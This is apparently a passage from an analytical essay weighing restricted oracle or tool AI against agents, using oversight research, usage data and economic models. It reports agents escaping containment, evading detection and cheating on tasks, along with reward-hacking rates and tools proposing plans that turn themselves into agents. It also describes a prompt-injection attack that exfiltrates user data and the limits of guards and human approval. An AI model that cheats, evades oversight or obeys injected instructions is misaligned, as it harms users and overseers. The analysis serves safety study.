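But the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers sell whatever their training produces. Suppose the best possible tool is worth 100 to a customer and the best possible agent 120. Training produces a tool worth 10 less than the best and an agent worth 20 less, because the agent is harder to train. The agent also costs 5 more to train and has a 1% chance of making a mistake that costs 1,000, which is an expected loss of 10. After these deductions, the tool is worth 90 and the agent 85.

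Counting failures and liability as part of V preserves the proof's inequality only if an agent can avoid those costs by holding back. The best agent would then act only when acting was worth the risk. But some costs come from the ability to act, even if the agent never uses it. If these are high enough, a system that can't act may be worth more than one that can but holds back. The developer pays for the extra training in any case, and an insurer may charge for what a system is able to do. An attacker can also use prompt injection to exploit an agent's access to a bank account, even if the agent would otherwise never have used it.

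Actual agents don't reliably hold back either. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Each time, the agents could have done nothing. The proof becomes a better guide to the market as training improves and agents come closer to their best possible behaviour. Until then, a customer has to compare particular products, including their failures.

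### Using an oracle to design its successor

In a 2019 LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes gave five replies to Gwern, some of them about coordination between developers. One reply was that if an oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a more powerful one, make the changes themselves and repeat the process with the new oracle. He called this bootstrapping. Byrnes marked the post as low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that it has some errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking.

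Bootstrapping could make oracles far better than they are now, but it may not close the gap with agents, because a rival can bootstrap with its agent too. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles a team's capabilities, and a generation takes 11 months for a team with an oracle and 10 months for a team with an agent. After 110 months, the oracle team has doubled its capabilities 10 times and has a system about 1,000 times as capable as its first. The agent team has doubled its capabilities 11 times and is ahead by a factor of two. This gap matters if the oracle team wanted a better system than its rival's, but not if it only wanted one that could do a certain job.

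The size of that lag depends on which steps of model development take the most time. If a training run takes two months, an afternoon discussing the oracle's proposal adds little delay. The lag is larger if progress comes from thousands of small experiments, because an agent can run them overnight, while people have to run every one that a text-only oracle suggests. A system that can act freely inside a closed environment would avoid most of that delay, provided the experiments need nothing from outside.

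One reader of the post objected that bootstrapping starts too late, because anything that deserves the name Oracle AI can already answer very technical questions about technology that nobody has invented. On this view, the hard part is building the first one. The reader also thought that an unconstrained agent would essentially always outperform an oracle working with people. Another reader replied that an agent working with people would outperform the oracle too, and that it might take a while before AI does better without people.

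Byrnes also suggested asking the oracle how to design a safe agent. Under this plan, the restriction has to survive competition only until the oracle has done that work. An unsupervised tool's advice may also lead to an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that anyone who asks a tool for a plan already has an unusually effective resource, the tool itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, or some complicated plan with the same effect. One commenter answered that a tool told to do a finite task and stop wouldn't create further agents to pursue the task, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent.

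A developer can have people reject such plans, but the rejected plans may be the ones that score best. Measuring delay would not detect any value lost through these rejections.

### Putting a predictor inside a scaffold

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a more developed reply in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose Scientist AI, a two-part system that takes no actions. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. They foresee it helping scientists, checking the actions that other AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI more safely. The last use resembles Byrnes's bootstrapping.

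They also argue that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by trial and error, because a system that only predicts can still work out which experiment to run. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Both give test A a 90% chance of success, so its result won't help to choose between them. The first gives test B a 90% chance and the second gives it 10%, so either result of test B leaves one theory nine times as likely as the other. On average, test A provides 0 bits of information about which theory is right, and test B provides about 0.53. The system can calculate this from its predictions alone, and a person then decides whether to run test B.

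*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into two parts. The Predictor estimates the probability that a given statement is true. A scaffold does everything else, including any searching or tool use, in code that people can audit. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

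Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, the dataset records most text as claims that someone made, and treats only things like measurements, proofs and computed results as facts, so the Predictor can learn to explain what people write without imitating them. Second, the training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero compares the danger of a predictor making its own predictions come true to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

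#### What the design recovers

The Predictor can spend more computation on a hard question. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true before answering. The scaffold can also look up information. Together, these abilities recover much of what Gwern said a tool would lack.

The design can also handle forecasts that affect what they predict, which Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle could not. Suppose that publishing a probability q for some event changes the event's true probability to 0.3 + 0.5q. A forecast of 0.3 would be wrong once published, because the true probability would become 0.45. A forecast of 0.6 would be right, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The Predictor can model the effect of publishing each forecast, and the scaffold looks for one that remains accurate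 after publication.

#### What it gives up

Scientist AI can't learn to influence people from the observed effects of its answers. Gwern reports that YouTube once replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained on the downstream effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". Scientist AI's training rules exist to prevent the effect that made this change so valuable to YouTube, so a developer has to do without the improvement. If someone later observes the consequences of the Predictor's answers, those observations can only be added to a larger dataset for a later training run.

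The system also withholds some answers. Before releasing one, a guardrail has the Predictor estimate the probability of a harm H, which the designers define, both if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. It then calculates

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, Δ is about 0.7, so the answer goes out when α is 1 and not when α is 0.5. An increase from 0.01% to 0.02% also gives about 0.7. A customer whose legitimate work comes anywhere near a rare disaster might therefore lose many answers that add very little risk, unless the designers treat probabilities that small as equal, which the method allows.

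The guardrail speeds up with the machine, while human review still takes six minutes. Suppose the guardrail's extra estimates triple the machine time of the 60-minute job. At today's speed, the job would take 180 minutes with the guardrail and 66 with human review. Once the machine is 20 times faster, both versions take 9 minutes, and beyond that the guardrail version is quicker. It still takes three times as long as an unguarded system, so a rival that skips the guardrail keeps an advantage.

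The larger uncertainty is how well the Predictor would perform. Bengio and colleagues show that its answers approach the ideal as computation grows, under assumptions they call plausible and want tested. They state what sorting text into claims and facts must achieve, but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

#### Whether the combined system still counts as restricted

How to classify a system built around the Predictor depends on its scaffold. If the scaffold only passes a person's questions to the Predictor and returns the answers, the system is an oracle. If the scaffold also reads stored documents, the system belongs with the read-only designs. If the scaffold chooses a search, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next step towards a goal, without a person carrying out the steps, the whole system is an agent even though the Predictor inside it is not. Bengio and colleagues write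 that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor in an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such scaffolds to future work.

Their main theorem concerns the Predictor behind its guardrail and bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous one. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar training score, multiplied by the most that training can scale up that share. They argue that both quantities are small but say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. An agent halfway through a bank transfer or a turn in the road may have no cautious way to stop, so the developer of an agentic version must supply a safe fallback for each situation.

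A system can have some agency even without tools. When a rumour can cause a bank run, a forecast that the bank will fail and a forecast that it will survive might each come true once published. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose between such forecasts by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. This rule is sensible, but a system that follows it is choosing what happens to the bank.

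An agentic version with a guardrail isn't a low-impact agent in Armstrong and Levinstein's sense either, because the guardrail blocks the harms its designers listed but allows any other large effect. Anyone comparing it with a rival's product should treat it as an agent with a safety filter. It may well be safer than the rival's agent, but if it sells well, that won't show that an oracle could have sold well too.

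#### Results so far

The evidence from 2026 is almost all theoretical. LawZero announced its safety argument in July. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement, says that the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions and that current research includes agentic extensions. Later that month, LawZero announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the core components at scale. In late November, LawZero's research page included an experiment in which existing language models detected changes to their own internal activity, but no comparison between a Scientist AI and an ordinary agent.

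In an interview recorded in April for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio suggested that agents built on an honest predictor might be more capable than today's because they would reason better. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, said critics reply that the frontier is moving so fast and costs so much to match that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Neither side has a working system to support its claim. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' agents such as Claude and Gemini. Customers would keep their agents, so sales of the guardrail would provide little evidence of what they would lose by switching to an oracle.

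## Measuring the gap on tasks

A developer can measure the performance gap by giving one model the same tasks twice, once with the restriction and once without it. This comparison doesn't measure whether customers would leave over the gap.

### Running the comparison

Suppose the bookkeeping firm wants to know what it loses by having a clerk approve every entry. It could proceed like this:

1. Draw jobs at random from real customers' work, and estimate how long each would take a person.
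2. Use one version of one model throughout, with the same instructions, computing budget and deadline.
3. Change only the restriction. In one arm of the test the clerk accepts each entry before the agent posts it, and in the other the agent posts freely.
4. Run every job several times in each arm, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which arm produced a result judge whether it is correct.
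6. Record success, elapsed time, money and human hours. Human hours include writing the instructions, approving actions, answering the agent's questions, and checking and repairing the result.

If the developer trains the restriction into the model, each arm needs its own version of the model, and the two versions should share as much of their training as possible. The cost of the extra training is then part of the restricted arm's cost.

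The net value of a job is

N = pV − C − wH − L

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, V is what a success is worth, C is the computing cost, w is the hourly wage, H is the number of human hours and L is the average damage from mistakes. The performance gap is N without the restriction minus N with it. Elapsed time stays in a separate column, because an hour's delay is worth a lot to one customer and nothing to another.

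Approving the 1,000 invoices takes the clerk 8 hours and 20 minutes, which costs $250 at $30 an hour. Say the agent gets 30 entries wrong and the clerk catches 20 of them. If an uncaught error costs $5 to fix later, approval saves $100 and the gap is $150 in favour of the unrestricted agent. At $12.50 an error the gap is zero, and above that the restricted product is worth more. If the clerk catches only four errors, each one would have to cost $62.50 for approval to break even. So to work out its gap, the firm has to know how many mistakes the clerk finds as well as how long approval takes.

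Computing costs can be large too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day.

The firm also needs enough tasks to distinguish the effect of the restriction from chance. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 100 tasks each. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 15 percentage points, so the test couldn't establish that either system was better. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, so the test would have needed well over 200 tasks to show that a 6-point difference is real. A firm that cares about a 3-point difference would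 need about 900.

### Mistakes that distort the result

OpenClaw and NanoBot differ in their scaffolds, and the main records lack complete details of the model settings, so Salman and colleagues attribute the differences in results to the whole systems rather than to any one component. A developer comparing its own oracle with a rival's agent has a worse version of this problem, because the underlying models certainly differ. If the rival's agent does better, the reason may be a better model, in which case lifting the restriction wouldn't help.

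A second mistake is to count lower resource use as a saving when the system failed the task. On 18 of the 23 tasks that Salman and colleagues recorded in most detail, NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw and used no more resources. But both systems failed on ten of those 18, and NanoBot's only advantage there was that it used fewer resources. A restricted system that gives up early would look efficient in the same way. Measuring cost per successful task avoids this mistake. A system that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $10 per success, while one that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $5.

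Comparing people who chose one setting with people who chose the other is also misleading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among customers on its team and enterprise plans, people who let a second model review the agent's actions ship about 25% more pull requests (batches of proposed code changes). This difference isn't a reliable estimate of how much human approval slows people down, because keen users may both switch approval off and write more code. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure what the code is worth. Anthropic could measure the effect of the setting by assigning it at random.

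Benchmarks can exaggerate the gap because their tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based forecasts with records of real work at Google and OpenAI. It estimates how long a task can be, in the time a person would need, for AI to succeed 80% of the time. The result was about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, about 16 at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours. Naam's adjustments are debatable, but they raise OpenAI's figure, so the discrepancy would be larger without them. A developer who used a benchmark to measure the value of letting AI act freely might conclude that customers would hand over whole days of work, when in practice they would have to step in several times an hour.

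### Agents alone and agents with people

OpenAI's November figures are the most detailed record of what agents finish without help in a real workplace. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports August to October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

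The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the tasks aren't a random sample of research work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers have learned which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The figures would instead understate progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks.

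An agent's success rate can be converted into time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. The researcher can delegate it, spend 20 minutes checking the result, and do the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. With success rate p, delegating saves 180p − 20 minutes on average. A restriction that makes the researcher approve each action would take another 40 minutes of the researcher's time.

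| Success rate | Minutes saved without approval | Minutes saved with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 21 | −19 |
| 46% (the same, October) | 63 | 23 |
| 25% (writing serving code) | 25 | −15 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 122 | 82 |

The restriction adds 40 minutes in every row, but its effect on the product's value varies. In March, an agent that needed approval would have been worse than no agent for these tasks. By October it would have saved some time, though only about a third as much as an agent that acted freely. For monitoring, the restricted agent keeps two thirds of the benefit. If tasks stay the same length, a fixed amount of review therefore takes away a smaller share of agents' value as they improve.

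The table is based on the assumption that approval only adds time. Approval may also raise the success rate, because a person watching the agent can correct mistakes early. In this example, each extra percentage point of success saves 1.8 minutes of rework, so an increase of about 22 points, from 46% to 68%, would offset the time spent on approval.

People do seem to make a large difference on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded uncertain cases. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, and a person who steps in once does much less than one who approves every action. Still, the realistic alternative to a restricted agent on such work is an agent with a person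 nearby, so the restriction adds only the extra time that the person spends.

Unrestricted agents also stop on their own to ask the user questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A fair test has to count the time people spend answering these questions in both arms.

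The same research suggests that the freedom to run for a long time matters in a small share of cases. In interactive use, the median stretch of work from an instruction to the next stop lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, only the longest one in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes. Most stretches therefore involve little waiting that could be eliminated. But each long stretch contains far more work, and a customer would most want an agent that doesn't need attention during these long stretches.

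Developers can't rely on users' impressions of how much time an AI system saves. Salman and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in code they knew well. Access to the AI tools of early 2025 made them 19% slower, though they had expected to be faster. The evaluation group METR followed this with a study whose raw results were consistent with newer agents speeding people up, but it couldn't reliably estimate the gain because of how participants were selected and because the time records were unreliable. Neither study measures the effect of restricting an AI, since both compare people who have AI with people who don't. Measuring that effect requires comparing two teams that have the same AI but different limits on what it may do.

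OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. For a team of ten, that means preferring six people with agents to ten without, which implies a belief that agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. That is a large number, but it comes from a hypothetical question to people who build the product, and it covers losing the agents altogether. A team that still had an oracle would lose less.

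### Whether people really review what they approve

The cost of human approval depends on how carefully people review each entry. If the clerk spends 2 seconds on each entry instead of 30, the 1,000 approvals take 33 minutes and cost about $17 instead of $250.

There is good evidence that users of coding agents approve actions in something like this way. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, higher than the 93% it had reported earlier. A high rate could mean that nearly all the actions are safe, so Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50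 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its name for review by a second model. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. A developer with a reviewing model this good would gain almost no safety by also requiring human approval, at least for commands of this kind.

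The testers were probably less careful than real users because they had less to lose on projects that weren't their own, but knowing that they were being evaluated probably made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval wear people down and that model review is better, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks. He described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop, in which an outside software package tells the agent to fetch some files as a routine step before testing, and the program that fetches them secretly sends out the user's data.

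Records of real use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Because the sample includes only flagged sessions, these percentages don't show how often harm occurs in general. Users also chose their own settings, so the percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from auto mode.

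Many users avoid being asked for approval. In the same report, 62% had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. More experienced users do this more often. In Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This may be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but it doesn't meet this restriction's requirement for human approval, because the action takes effect before the person objects.

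Outside its own coding product, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its API. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude classified the actions from limited context, and being involved in some way can mean much less than approving each action. The lower share for complex tasks is what one would expect if approval takes more effort on jobs with more steps.

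People look harder at some requests than others. When Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time, though they may often have preferred another approach rather than thought the plan dangerous. Even so, a firm that asks for approval once per plan gets a decision that someone has probably thought about, and the time spent on approvals no longer grows with the number of actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did when users had to approve actions by default, which gives some idea of how much waiting a developer can remove by asking less often.

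In its own test, the firm should therefore time the clerk and also insert entries it knows to be wrong, then count how many the clerk catches early and late in the day. If nobody reads the prompts in the restricted arm, the performance gap will be small, but the developer will have measured the performance lost to a restriction that isn't really in place.

### What impact penalties and action guards cost

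Researchers first used small simulated worlds to measure how much impact penalties reduce an agent's performance. In the grid maps of Turner and colleagues, a well-designed penalty reduced performance little outside the shutdown test. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied the method to SafeLife, which has larger, randomly generated levels where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. They had the agent preserve its ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal. The agent completed its assigned task and avoided many side effects, with an overhead they judged modest.

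These experiments are useful mainly as a model of how to report the tradeoff between task performance and side effects. They score the two separately, so a reader can see how much performance is lost for a given reduction in side effects. Because usefulness falls in jumps, a developer should run such a test at many values of the weight λ. Testing ten values with five training runs each takes 50 runs that an unrestricted rival doesn't need.

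Their results don't carry over directly to language-model agents, whose developers mostly use guards that inspect actions. One such guard, Claude Code's auto mode, is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, so it roughly resembles the low-impact designs. In one case inside Anthropic, the guard stopped Claude when it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. If the guard blocks it three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

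Those blocks could hinder the customer's work. At one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one. Anthropic regards this as evidence that the guard is working without slowing legitimate tasks, but the percentage alone can't show that. A developer would also need to know how many of the blocked actions were harmless and how long the agent took to get around each block. The 25% difference in pull requests doesn't help here, because it doesn't compare auto mode with an agent that has no checks, which is what a less careful rival would sell.

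The benefit of a guard is easier to measure, and it varies with the model. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each on several coding agents, with and without model review as a guard. The attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access and 5.83% when a model reviewed its actions. The average for Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% without review and zero with it. Review therefore prevented about 13 successful attacks per 100 attempts on OpenAI's model and fewer than one per 1,000 on Anthropic's. Because review adds little protection against these attacks for Anthropic's models, even a small loss of performance might not be justified for that purpose alone.

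The comparison between companies warrants some caution. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model, and OpenAI released a new version of its review system soon afterwards. The testers also used their own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that both companies build into theirs. Comparing each model with and without its guard is more reliable because the model stays the same.

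A developer should also include tasks that depend on the kind of behaviour it is trying to limit. A test that measured only harm would miss a loss like the drop in favours in *The Helpful Agent Problem*.

### Subtracting the cost of failures

An agent that saves $50 on each task is worth less than that if it sometimes does damage. If failures happen at rate f and the restriction would prevent all of them, the saving disappears when the average failure costs

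C = $50 / f

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, publishes figures that can stand in for f. In early December 2026 it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a system passes the check on its work without really doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

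No restriction prevents every failure, so the last column below repeats the calculation for a restriction that catches only 13.6% of failures. This is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

| Failure rate | Break-even cost if the restriction prevents all failures | Break-even cost if it prevents 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $6,250 | about $46,000 |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | about $1,220 | about $9,000 |
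| 8.0% (invented, for comparison) | $625 | about $4,600 |
| 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | about $98 | about $720 |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | about $80 | about $590 |

If a failure costs $1,000 on average, a fully effective restriction is worth having at a failure rate of 8% but not at 4.1%. If the clerk just clicks through the prompts, the restriction isn't worth having at either rate. The financial case for a restriction therefore weakens as models become more reliable, unless customers also trust them with work where failures cost more.

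An average can hide a few very expensive failures. If 99 of every 100 failures cost $100 each and the other costs $500,000, the average is $5,099. That is below the break-even cost if 0.8% of tasks fail, but far above it if 4.1% do. At the 0.8% rate, however, a $500,000 failure occurs only once in 12,500 tasks. A firm that tried the agent on 1,000 tasks would have about one chance in 13 of seeing one, and would otherwise conclude that failures cost $100. If the damage falls on someone other than the customer, the customer and the developer may both leave it out of their estimates.

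The rates are the weakest part of this calculation because they come from tests. Gray Swan's scenarios give the agent a chance to cheat, and TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work. The rate per task therefore depends on how many chances a task offers. If a task offers ten independent chances, a model that cheats on 0.8% of chances will cheat at least once in 7.7% of tasks, and a model that cheats on 4.1% will do so in 34%. If only one task in 20 offers a chance, the 0.8% rate falls to 0.04% per task and the break-even cost rises to $125,000.

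Cheating rates also depend on the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity exercises in which models had to find hidden strings by a permitted route. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. Because GPT-5.4 is an older model and the task was different, this rate neither confirms nor contradicts Gray Swan's numbers for the newer models. Much cheating in ordinary work only means the task has to be redone, while some honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong records, do far more damage and aren't counted in a cheating rate.

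The bookkeeping firm can get a better figure from its own work by letting the agent prepare entries as if it were free to post them, having a careful reviewer check them all before anything reaches the ledger, and counting what would have gone wrong. If 1,000 tasks produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, failures costing $16,700 each would cancel the $50 saving. A wrong ledger entry seldom costs that much, but a payment to the wrong bank account might.

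## Estimating the loss in growth, customers and strategic position

A restriction that adds $50 or 40 minutes to each task might eliminate a large part of a country's growth, or cause a developer no loss. The loss depends on how many tasks the restriction affects, who else offers an unrestricted system, and how readily customers or governments switch to it.

### RAND's comparison of two economies

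*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, estimated the loss for a whole economy. It covers two imagined futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems do whole jobs without people, and firms can add more of these systems by buying computing hardware.

In Tool World, people do all the work, and the economy's output is

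Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. Sytsma sets α, which measures how strongly output responds to capital, at 0.35. In Agent World, N agents join the workforce and each does the work of ω people, with ω somewhere between 1 and 10:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Suppose 100 workers gain 20 agents that can each do the work of five people. The effective workforce doubles to 200, and output rises by 57% with the same machines and technology.

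The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys. A richer economy buys more, so growth in Agent World leads to further growth. Hardware also gets 15% cheaper each year until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also raise the number of agents that each unit of hardware can run. Sytsma uses this to roughly represent agents helping to build more agents.

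Technology improves through research, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Tool World has only human researchers, and AI makes each of them 10% to 90% more productive. Agent World adds AI researchers, each as productive as 1 to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows the right values for most of the numbers that describe AI in the model, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

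| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a minority of runs with explosive growth pull that average up. The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points a year, and an economy growing at Agent World's median rate for 20 years would end up about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. A government weighing a restriction would want both numbers, because 1.65 is closer to the typical run but leaves out the small chance of an enormous gain.

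Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. These runs had little hardware and inefficient agents. They can occur because Sytsma's equation for research in Agent World leaves out the boost people get from tools. If 100 researchers have tools that make them 50% more productive, Tool World has the equivalent of 150 researchers. Agent World, with the same 100 people and 20 agents each as good as a person, has the equivalent of 120. A real economy with agents could keep its tools too, so these runs are a poor argument for restriction.

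Agent World's advantage comes mostly from economies that hand over nearly all their research to agents. When agents made up over 90% of researchers, the advantage exceeded 15 percentage points a year by 2045. Growth improved only marginally when they made up less than a quarter, so in this model a government that permits a few research agents gains little over one that permits none.

Sytsma also calculated that for Tool World to be as good as Agent World, the benefits that the model leaves out, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025. The lower figure applies to a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the rare runs with exceptionally fast growth. The range is lower than a 3.55-fold difference might suggest, because most of the difference comes late and Sytsma discounts the future at 8% a year, so a dollar of output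 in 2045 counts for 21 cents. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output.

The 2.8 figure is equivalent to raising Tool World's output by 23% throughout the period. It assumes the least cautious planner that Sytsma considers. For that planner, about a 10% chance that agents would wipe out the whole economy at the start would cancel the agents' advantage. More cautious planners would accept only a smaller risk.

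Even a temporary slowdown is expensive in this model. Arriving a year earlier at the point where agents can multiply is worth about 60% of a year's output in the median case, though Sytsma's range is 20% to 380%.

### What the comparison assumes

Tools add little to output in this model, largely because Sytsma assumes that they raise it only by helping researchers. Tool World's economy therefore gains nothing when a clerk uses an oracle to prepare entries twice as fast. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of occupations, but uses them only to set the range for researchers. If tools made every worker 30% more productive, the production equation would give about 19% more output immediately. That is six times the 3% that Tool World gains over 20 years relative to the economy without AI.

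The 90% cap on what a tool can add also rules out a superhuman oracle. Sytsma's tools are narrow systems, while the agents match or exceed people at every kind of mental work. The comparison therefore varies both how capable the AI is and whether it may act by itself, but the performance gap concerns only whether it may act. An oracle that made each researcher ten times as productive would produce ideas about five times as fast as the best tool in the simulations, but neither simulated world includes one.

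Sytsma also treats agents and workers as perfect substitutes, so enough agents can replace everyone. But studies of existing AI suggest that people and AI complement each other, and Sytsma says that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if they continued to do so. Nobody has measured the most important number in the model, which is how many agents a unit of hardware can run, and Sytsma's range for it spans a factor of 1,000.

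Several other assumptions favor Agent World. Its agents are safe and do what people want, and workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other roles or leisure. Sytsma describes the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit.

The model also has no rivals. It represents one advanced economy, without trade, the spread of technology between countries, or war. The gap it produces is therefore the loss from a rule that restricts everyone to tools, not the loss to a country that restricts itself while others don't. A country that acted alone could buy goods made by AI agents abroad and copy their ideas, which would reduce its loss. But it could also lose investment and face a much richer adversary.

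The study gives governments reason to expect large gains from agents if agents can replace people almost completely and safely. It gives much weaker support to the claim that an economy relying on a good oracle would fall far behind, because most of the gap results from the limits Sytsma places on tools.

### How a performance gap costs one firm its customers

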